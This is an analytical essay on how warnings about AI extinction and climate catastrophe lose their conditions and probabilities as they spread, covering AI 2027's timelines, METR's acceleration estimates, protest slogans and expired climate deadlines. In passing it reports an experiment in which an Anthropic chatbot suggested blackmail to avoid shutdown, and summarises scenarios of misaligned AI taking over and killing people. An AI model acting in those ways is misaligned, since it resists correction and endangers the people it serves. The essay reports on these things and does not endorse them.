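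The clearest change from "could" to "will" came from a critic. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, wrote that Coxon quit because of fears that AI "will wipe out humanity", and that Hubinger had given a "10% chance" of it. The first claim overstates Coxon's certainty, and the second understates Hubinger's alarm by presenting his minimum as his estimate. Reporting only the near end of a range made SR15 sound more frightening, but the same habit made Hubinger's warning sound milder. Jones was arguing that such predictions are hype, and an opponent can gain from making a warning categorical because a flat prediction is easier to ridicule than a one-in-ten chance.

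### The year in *AI 2027*

Five authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over its coding and then its research. The AIs improve themselves until, around the end of 2027, they far exceed the best humans at every mental task.

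AI 2027 has two endings, and humanity does not go extinct in 2027 in either. In the "race" ending, a committee of officials and company staff votes to continue despite signs that the AI is misaligned. The AIs spend 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories, then kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, once they no longer need people to keep the power on. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and people survive, though Lifland told AXRP that they only barely do.

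Even for superintelligence, the year was the authors' mode, meaning the single most likely year, rather than a confident forecast. A median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and it falls later than the mode when a forecaster thinks something might come soon but could also take decades. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on Astral Codex Ten the day the scenario came out, Alexander asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and admitted that they had kept the year partly "because it would be annoying to change".

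Detail made the story still less likely as a whole. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to choose the most probable answer on the big questions, then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. They gave the AI's particular goals, for example, only about a 10% or 20% chance. Lifland also said in the interview that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance to human-level AI by the end of 2027, and that many of the authors had thought a misaligned AI about 50% likely to kill everyone. Even if every such AI were misaligned, the chance of building one by then and later dying of it would be roughly 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, which is far from a flat prediction of death.

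Readers had some excuse, however, for taking the scenario as a prediction. The website opens with "We predict", calls the story the authors' "best guess" and gives their goal as "predictive accuracy". It also calls the story one of many possible futures, and warns that the crucial stage could go up to about five times faster or slower. But readers see the year in the name, while the warning is in the middle of a very long page. Lifland acknowledges that the name contributed to more focus on timing than the authors had anticipated. They had included a second ending partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were. In November 2025 they added a note at the top saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

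### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The misreading became obvious when the forecasts changed. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his expected dates. The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent ran a similar story, quoting Kokotajlo as saying his forecast was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Inc's headline said he had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long was left.

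*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, objected that several articles had compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one. This exaggerates any delay, because the median was later than the mode all along. Some articles had also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Inc's headline contains a bigger mistake, which the "twelve years" slogan shares. It gives the date for the arrival of very capable AI as the date of a later and less certain event, the death of everybody.

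The same post lists the two men's past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. They now define AGI as AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
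| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The news stories covered only the period since April 2025, in which both medians moved later by two to four years. In the four years before that, Lifland's median had moved earlier by 29 years. Over the whole period, he came to believe that AGI is near, then moved his forecast modestly later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They published their errors unprompted, which Hallam never did for the death tolls he predicted.

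The dates soon began to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change. The forecasters all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

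The biggest single reason was a report from METR, an independent evaluator that had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the findings. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

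Lifland and colleagues turn these numbers into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They take 80% of the extra speed of 0.9, which is 0.72, and add it to the original pace of 1. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at those extremes. So the figure that puts the world five months ahead of the scenario depends on one uncertain estimate and one guess. But Lifland and colleagues' previous model gave such a large acceleration by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's more aggressive assumptions, and a result that surprising is a good reason to revise a forecast.

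The update states clearly that all of its forecasts assume companies do not deliberately slow down. The forecasters also call for such a slowdown, so they hope people will make their forecast wrong. The post's title is less cautious than its text. It says that the intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AIs improving AIs, looks like it "will happen in 2027 after all". The news portal's Chinese headline keeps more of the qualification, saying only that the super-researcher may come next year.

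If the year passes without an intelligence explosion, sceptics will almost certainly quote the title as the forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report, including many from sceptics. Paul Christiano, one of the most respected alignment researchers, predicted a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

### "AI will kill us all"

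Stop AI is a protest group whose members have been arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. At a San Francisco protest in September 2025, the group carried posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The slogan includes no condition or probability. Hubinger's "could kill all humans" expresses uncertainty and is short enough to fit on the same poster.

The slogan also leaves out more than the book title does. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about a machine that nobody has built, and according to the essay defending them, they see hope in specialised AI for medicine. A passer-by who knows AI as a chatbot would reasonably assume the poster is about chatbots and find it absurd.

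Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, nevertheless thinks the protesters communicate better than the researchers, because people doubt that the researchers mean what they say, whereas nobody doubts that Stop AI does. His other examples are Hubinger's post and one by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. Wennerberg finds their composure bizarre, and writes that he would be out of his mind, and would not be making charts, if he believed there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year.

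Wennerberg may be right that a calm tone makes an extreme claim hard to believe. But his summary gives a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, and nobody he quotes said that. Hubinger's 10% was for a decade, and Shlegeris's 20% covered being dead, being enslaved and suffering from the collateral damage of events such as a major war. Wennerberg takes the researchers at face value and has no wish to mislead, but his summary shortens the period and counts milder outcomes as extinction.

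Of the people discussed here, only Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to the poster's claim, and even they would add "if anyone builds superintelligence". Hubinger considers the death of everyone well worth worrying about but has not said it is more likely than not. Lifland gives it less than an even chance even if an AI is misaligned. Coxon gave no probability in his announcement. Refuting the poster's claim therefore does not answer Hubinger, Lifland or Coxon, and campaigners who cite them in support of it are wrong to imply that they agree.

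Stronger wording also draws more viewers to online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one that flopped about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Like the "twelve years", the detail was in the source, but putting it in the title gives viewers a distorted idea of the experiment's main subject. ControlAI, a British non-profit, has worked with video makers on titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

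### Is doom talk a form of advertising?

Many critics on the left think that predictions of extinction help AI companies. Jones calls them "criti-hype", self-criticism that is really a boast about the product's power, and wonders whether the next announced catastrophe will be real or a prelude to a share sale. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, describes the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that promotes the companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story on everyone else and that journalists assume its engineers know best. The presenter of Newsnight could only say "Wow. Oh my god." when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the programme.

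Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI founders' talk of doom has backfired, and that they seem baffled when the public believes them. It recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

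The charge does not fit the three cases well. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the product. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but saying that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be a poor way to advertise them. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that safety advocates are not trying to help the companies, though he conceded that many risk being "too cozy" with them.

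According to the Inquirer, political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also attack the safety movement as "doomers" who obstruct American progress and want rules that favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Apocalyptic talk may have helped companies when they were raising money and hurt them once they needed public tolerance. But people still disagree about whether its main effect today is to sell AI or to turn customers away, and neither side offers a measurement.

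Ball's complaint still holds, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Interviewers should ask how Hubinger arrived at 10% and what would change his mind, as Andrew Neil asked Extinction Rebellion for its evidence. Jones is right to demand the same, but in October he wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. METR's report, published four weeks later, is evidence of this, although its 80% is a guess and faster progress is not yet an uncontrolled explosion. Jones himself takes seriously the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure. He fears that exaggeration will make people stop listening to warnings about these dangers and about everyday harms such as bias.

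### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Substack account under the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

If the account is the suspect's, it shows an interest in the book but not that the book led to the attack, because a person already angry with AI companies might well seek out a book that condemns their work. Lehane also speaks for a company that stands to benefit from discrediting its critics, which is a reason to ask him for more evidence than a blog post, even though he may be right.

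A connection is still possible in principle. Someone who is told that everyone will die could reason, as Mark Lynas did about Hallam's billion deaths, that certain death on such a scale would justify violence. Stating a probability would not necessarily prevent that reasoning, since a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 800 million deaths. A better answer is that the violence would not prevent the deaths. An attack on one executive's house does not stop his company, let alone its competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book to rally decision-makers and ordinary people.

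## Expired predictions as an argument against new warnings

People who dismiss warnings about AI often quote older warnings whose dates have passed. One they often quote is a tweet that Greta Thunberg posted on 21 June 2018, when she was 15 and, according to the fact-checkers at EDMO BELUX, two months from starting her school strike. Quoting an article, she wrote that a top climate scientist was warning that climate change "will wipe out all of humanity" unless people stopped using fossil fuels "over the next five years". In 2023, critics treated the tweet as a failed prophecy because humanity had survived.

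### From a seminar to a tweet

The scientist was James Anderson, a Harvard atmospheric chemist best known for establishing that chlorofluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer. In the Forbes article *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*, McMahon (2018) reported on a talk Anderson gave at the University of Chicago that January. By this account, Anderson argued that cutting emissions was no longer enough. Within five years, people would also have to transform industry on the scale of the Second World War, take carbon out of the air and reflect sunlight away from the poles. He put the chance that any permanent Arctic ice would remain after 2022 at "essentially zero". The article mentions seven metres of sea-level rise from the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, but not human extinction.

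A month later, the now-defunct website Grit Post rewrote the Forbes story under a headline about humans going extinct unless they fixed climate change by 2023, according to *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023). Thunberg copied the opening sentence of the Grit Post article. Grit Post kept a condition and the five years but replaced an irreversible loss of ice with human extinction, which doesn't quite match any of the four changes that turned SR15 into a slogan.

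Anderson later called the extinction claim a "complete fabrication". According to Snopes, he explained that he had been showing data on floating sea ice and had said that none would remain by 2022 at the current rate of loss. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn't predict the world would end in June 2023* found no recording or transcript of the talk, so it is hard to check his account against the reporter's quotations. Even the projection he described did not come true. In 2023 he said that the last 15–20% of the floating ice had survived because Greenland's glaciers protected it, an effect that a linear extrapolation from past losses could not have shown.

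Thunberg deleted the tweet some time after 7 March 2023 and did not answer when Snopes asked about it. Within days the activist Charlie Kirk was sharing a headline saying she had predicted that the world would end in 2023. The filmmaker Dinesh D'Souza wrote that she had predicted it would end "without action by 2023", which was closer to the original. *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet* (O'Rourke, 2023) describes how some people celebrated "Greta Thunberg Day" on the tweet's fifth anniversary, and Donald Trump Jr. joined in. Craig Mackinlay, a British Conservative MP, called the tweet another wrong doomsday prediction.

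The fact-checkers agree that most of these posts were false, because the five years were the deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not the date of extinction. Some headlines about *AI 2027* made the same mistake by giving the date for very capable AI as the date of everyone's death. But the correction does little to help climate campaigners. People did not stop using fossil fuels by June 2023, so if the tweet was right, humanity is already certain to die out at some unstated time. Nobody has refuted that, but anyone who believed it would have no reason to keep campaigning.

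### Three years to safeguard the climate

Thunberg was a teenager repeating a flawed news story, but eminent experts have also set deadlines that lapsed. In a June 2017 comment in Nature entitled "Three years to safeguard our climate", Figueres, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2017) argued that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Christiana Figueres had headed the UN's climate secretariat when governments negotiated the Paris Agreement. Her co-authors included Schellnhuber and Rockström, whose remarks on carrying capacity Hallam's defenders later relied on.

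They started from a carbon budget, estimating that the world could still emit between 150 and 1,050 GtCO2, depending on the method of calculation, with a midpoint of 600. At 41 GtCO2 a year, the midpoint would last about 15 years, but emissions would then have to drop to zero almost at once. Starting cuts earlier would allow a more gradual decline. If emissions had stayed level until 2020 and then fallen in a straight line, the world could have taken about 23 years to reach zero within the 600 GtCO2 budget. If the decline had started in 2025, the world would have had about 13 years. On this arithmetic, delay makes the task steadily harder, and 2020 was their judgement of when it would become too hard.

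The deadline soon sounded more final. The headline of the World Economic Forum's *These experts say we have three years to save the planet* (2017) replaced safeguarding the climate with saving the planet, though it went on to specify the worst effects of climate change. Schellnhuber himself warned in the Potsdam Institute's *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020* (2017) that the world "may be fatally wounded by negligence until 2020".

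Figueres and colleagues also set milestones in six sectors, all listed in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Three years to safeguard our climate* (2017). They admitted that these might be "idealistic at best, unrealistic at worst". In Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), the environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds compared the milestones with the latest data when the deadline arrived. Some were too vague to measure, such as a call for cities to start "action plans", and he found that the world had met none of the others.

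| Target for 2020 | Latest figure available in mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| No approvals of coal plants after 2020 | 68 GW of new coal capacity added in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Less than 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
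| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | About $255 billion (2019) |

Emissions did fall in 2020, but the pandemic caused the drop. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for that year, more than the 41 billion that Figueres and colleagues started from.

A prediction can still be correct after its deadline has passed. The essay's main claim was about what would happen if emissions did not begin a lasting decline in 2020, and they did not. UNEP now considers it impossible to stay below 1.5°C, so the essay was right about the stricter Paris goal. It was probably too gloomy about the looser goal of staying well below 2°C, since warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C on UNEP's most ambitious pathway. Critics who call the essay a false alarm are mostly blaming its authors for governments' failure to act.

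Reynolds thought that such deadlines did harm anyway, because they discouraged supporters and damaged campaigners' credibility. Asayama and colleagues had also feared a loss of credibility, and Reynolds thought it especially likely if advocates simply announced a new date.

### How many dates have passed

Thunberg's tweet and the Nature essay belong to a long series of warnings. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. Predictions made before 2000 and those made later both placed the catastrophe about 20 years ahead on average. About 43% of the predictions did not mention any uncertainty.

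Rode and Fischbeck attribute the damage to credibility to the fact that people can observe only the failed forecasts of an apocalypse. Anyone can judge an ordinary forecaster by comparing hits with misses, but an apocalypse has no earlier cases. Each time a predicted date passes, the forecasters lose some trust, and they have no successes to help them regain it.

The proportion of predictions that had expired, 61%, depends mostly on how long ago people made them and how far ahead they looked, so it is not a failure rate. A collection like this may include deadlines for action, such as Thunberg's five years, alongside dates for disaster, and only a date for disaster is proved wrong if it passes without one. Still, it is a bad sign when the predicted time until disaster never gets shorter. If the forecasters had been learning from events, those writing after 2000 should have expected disaster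 within fewer years than those writing in 1970 did, or stopped expecting it.

### False alarms about tornadoes and ice

Weather researchers can measure the cry-wolf effect more directly, because forecasters issue many warnings and it is soon clear which were false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different rates of false alarms. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people, other things being equal. This is probably because people who had heard more false alarms were less inclined to take shelter, although casualty figures alone cannot confirm it.

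*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that, and their impressions were unrelated to the actual rate in their own county. People can hardly lose trust because of false alarms they have not noticed. The actual rate also did not predict whether residents took protective action.

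In a laboratory experiment that LeClerc and Joslyn published in 2015, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but the effect was small, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, leading participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

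The cry-wolf effect could be stronger or weaker for climate deadlines than for tornado warnings. Climate deadlines expire years after they are set, when most people have forgotten them, but opponents have a motive to bring them up again, as Trump Jr. did on the anniversary of Thunberg's tweet. The people most likely to see such a reminder may have already distrusted climate campaigners, and so had little trust to lose. The tornado studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible for climate and AI, but they don't show how large it would be.

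### Coxon beside Thunberg and Ehrlich

Three days after Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, the American opinion site Issues & Insights used the record of expired predictions against him. Its article *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with quotations from Coxon, Thunberg and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, as if the three had made the same kind of mistake.

The column opens with a line it attributes to Coxon, "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." In his post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote "could" and attributed the belief to the people building AI. The column gives his correct wording a few lines later. It similarly cuts Thunberg's reference to a top climate scientist, so that a claim she had passed on appears to be her own.

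Ehrlich rightly comes off worst of the three, because only his prediction has expired and failed. According to the column, he predicted in 1970 that 100–200 million people a year would starve to death during the next ten years. Reynolds quotes a similar sentence from 1968, in which Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions to starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in that decade killed far fewer people. Ehrlich's prediction was categorical and ruled out any rescue. Thunberg's was conditional and gave no date for the outcome, while Coxon was describing a possibility whose date is still years away.

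The column also quotes President Jimmy Carter, who said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. It leaves out his condition that consumption keep rising by 5% a year, which did not happen. Proven reserves also include only the oil that companies have found and can profitably extract, so the figure grows as they look for more.

The column could have quoted its sources correctly and still made its main point, that experts have predicted the end so often that one more prediction is no cause for concern. Two other writers have argued this more carefully.

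### Why apocalypses keep failing to arrive

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in the 1930s that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly from the air. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. Civilisation survived, and Landau-Taylor concludes that demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

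In the typical course he describes, intellectuals begin with a usually sound argument that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions but adding careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years people tire of waiting and lose interest, without anyone admitting that the apocalypse isn't coming. He thinks the step from "possible in principle" to "soon" is unjustified, that the experts behind the graphs "just kind of feel a vibe", and that warnings about AI depend on the same step.

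In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalls that Ehrlich based his famine predictions on rough sums, and that *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 backed similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. He sees AI forecasts as the latest case of extending an exponential curve until it predicts that everyone dies, and says computers give such forecasts an "illusory objectivity". He has more sympathy for climate activists but thinks they argue in much the same way. His political objection is that using numbers turns a decision affecting everybody into a technical matter on which only certain experts may speak.

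However, Recht's conclusion undermines his comparison. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. Nobody was trying to cause the famines Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right about the companies' aims, superhuman AI is more likely to arrive than the earlier apocalypses were, whatever its consequences.

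### Which predictions belong in the record

An argument from past failures depends on which predictions the critic counts. Landau-Taylor counts widely believed threats to civilisation, which is a more sensible set than every scare about a new technology, but it still contains very different claims. Nuclear winter, for example, is supposed to follow a large nuclear war, and there has not been one, so the fact that no nuclear winter has occurred since the 1980s is no reason to doubt the theory. He does give a proper reason to doubt it, which is that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than the models predicted.

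He also counts global warming as a failed apocalypse, but he calls the belief that it would make the world uninhabitable scientifically baseless. The prediction that failed was therefore the popular version of the warning, which never appeared in the IPCC's reports.

Baldwin was wrong too, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population. Someone who had dismissed Baldwin's warning and expected an ordinary future would have been at least as badly mistaken. Recording predictions only as right or wrong treats a false alarm the same as an exaggerated warning of a real disaster.

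A particular forecaster's record is more relevant than a whole genre's. The Guardian's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recalled that Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That categorical prediction of extinction from another powerful technology is a better reason to discount his confidence than anything Ehrlich wrote. Landau-Taylor observes that Yudkowsky makes a point of avoiding dates, but that habit came later. The failed prediction has no bearing on Hubinger or Lifland, who did not make it.

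### Dangers that people averted

Some predictions fail because people believe them and act to prevent the outcome. Ozone depletion is the clearest case. Research on CFCs by Anderson, the scientist behind Thunberg's tweet, contributed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to limit the chemicals. It would be wrong to list ozone depletion now as a scare that came to nothing, because the warnings helped bring about that agreement.

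Landau-Taylor comes close to doing this. He cites clean rivers, the end of acid rain and the replacement of CFCs as evidence that industrial society could handle problems that the prophets of the 1970s thought fatal. But he also mentions that most wealthy countries made these improvements compulsory. Those countries had a reason to act because people had raised the alarm. The Guardian's examples of false alarms include Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, although programmers had spent years correcting the fault. People still disagree about how much would have broken without that work.

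The Dossier objects that this reply makes alarmism impossible to refute, because the alarmists are right if the disaster comes and can claim that "we caught it just in time" if it does not. That is a fair complaint about anyone who uses the reply as a general excuse, but people can check the claim in a particular case. For ozone, they can identify the chemical, the reaction, the treaty and the fall in production that followed. Ehrlich cannot use the excuse, because he predicted famine whatever anyone did. If campaigners claim in 2035 that a slowdown saved the world from AI, they should have to show what the slowdown prevented.

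### What survivors can observe

If a warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose a thousand planets each face eight separate dangers, and each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 430 planets survive all eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If the chance is 1% each time, about 923 survive. In either case, historians on every surviving planet find only false alarms, so they cannot tell from the record alone whether the chance was 10% or 1%.

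Philosophers disagree about what such historians should conclude. Some hold that historians can learn nothing about the size of the dangers from survival, because they could not have observed anything else. Others treat survival as ordinary evidence that the dangers are small, because small dangers make survival more likely.

Even if survival counts as evidence, it counts mainly against confident warnings. If the chance of extinction had been 90% on each of eight occasions, the odds of surviving them all would be one in a hundred million, so nearly all of eight such estimates must have been badly wrong. If the chance had been 10% each time, survival would be unremarkable. A long run of failed predictions of apocalypse is therefore a good reason to distrust near-certainty, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, unless their arguments are much better than their predecessors'. It is only a weak reason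 to reject an estimate like Hubinger's, which starts at 10%.

The point about survivors also excuses very few of the failed predictions, because it applies only to disasters that would leave no witnesses. Mass starvation, empty oil wells and an ice-free Arctic would have left billions of witnesses, so those failed predictions count in full. Likewise, people can judge those who warn about AI without waiting for extinction, by checking their smaller predictions along the way, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded their own scenario.

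### How certainty helps a prediction spread

Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts that mention uncertainty have a smaller online presence. Scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other people. News coverage that seems to neglect scientists may therefore be "anti-uncertainty" and not "anti-science". If so, the predictions that everyone remembers are a biased sample of experts' warnings. The warnings stated with the most certainty spread furthest, and they are also the easiest to prove wrong.

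Thunberg's tweet is an example of this selection. Critics of climate science still quote it, and it is the version furthest from what Anderson says he told his audience.

Landau-Taylor's history is most useful as a reason to check what experts actually said. If warnings tend to lose their caveats as they spread, then hearing that AI will kill everyone is weak evidence that any particular expert believes it. The history can't settle whether the expert is right. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs to be examined on its technical merits, and he thinks the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation. Evidence about present-day AI, such as METR's measurements of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, is far more relevant to that claim than the failure of Ehrlich's famine predictions.

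## Which lessons from climate hold for AI campaigns

Some people who think AI may be dangerous have turned to the climate movement for advice on how to say so. *Notes from the other existential risk*, which a climate professional published in August 2026, offers five lessons. The essayist thinks climate advocates treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, rejected adaptation as surrender, misjudged China, relied too heavily on facts and fear, and overestimated what a crisis would do. These are one practitioner's reflections, and the essay includes no data on audiences. Other proposals come from scientists who objected to particular slogans and from campaigners who have tested messages on the public.

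### Dates and conditions

Asayama and colleagues advised against climate deadlines, as did Jesse Reynolds in Legal Planet, partly because campaigners can lose credibility when a deadline passes. But Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, defended the twelve-year deadline as "entirely wrong, and oh so right", and a 2021 experiment found that it increased support for making climate change a government priority.

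AI campaigners have a better reason to give a date than climate campaigners had. The "twelve years" figure came from misreading a report, but many AI forecasters do expect superhuman AI within a few years, and leaving that out would hide the main reason for the campaigners' urgency. They can present the date as a forecast, attach a probability and publish their revisions, as *AI 2027* does. They should avoid naming a year after which it will be too late. A campaign can still set a deadline for its demand, such as a new law by the end of the parliamentary session, because missing that deadline shows only that lawmakers did not act.

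The essayist suggests looking for preparations that would help in any scenario instead of arguing about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Governments could use that advice, and it suits people who expect the danger to grow gradually. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that one particular step would be fatal, so they could not follow the advice without misrepresenting their own view.

Hallam's claim of six billion deaths left out the condition of at least 4°C of warming, and it is the best argument for keeping the "if" in a warning. An "if" need not sound reassuring, though AI campaigners may reply that it does, especially when several companies are already trying to meet the condition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment,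 he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. His condition identifies what to prevent and weakens the warning very little.

### Quoting experts and correcting allies

Asayama and colleagues also objected to attributing the twelve-year deadline to science. AI campaigners have no equivalent report to misquote. Their best-known source is the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk that AI scientists and company heads signed, which contains no probability or date.

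A survey of AI researchers from the same year is easier to misuse. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 1,321 researchers estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. A campaigner who says that scientists put the chance of extinction at 16% has used the higher average and left out disempowerment. Figures from famous individuals don't all measure the same thing. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction beside the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction.

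Exact quotation may also persuade better. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work for the non-profit ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. She writes that simply asserting that AI poses an extinction risk invites the question "How so?", which a policy adviser lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She had more success reading out the 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. When some lawmakers objected that chief executives talk up the danger to attract investors, she answered that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. She did not compare the two approaches systematically, but AI campaigners have no obvious reason to resist this lesson, since accuracy has no downside for them here.

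Correcting allies, which Asayama and colleagues also wanted scientists to do, is harder. Extinction Rebellion (XR) shows what can happen when a correction comes late. When Zion Lights criticised the six billion figure after leaving, XR accused her of using the "repentant environmentalist" tactic of gaining credibility inside the movement and then attacking it. If XR's own scientists had withdrawn the number in August 2019, Lights would not have had to choose between defending it and embarrassing a founder on television.

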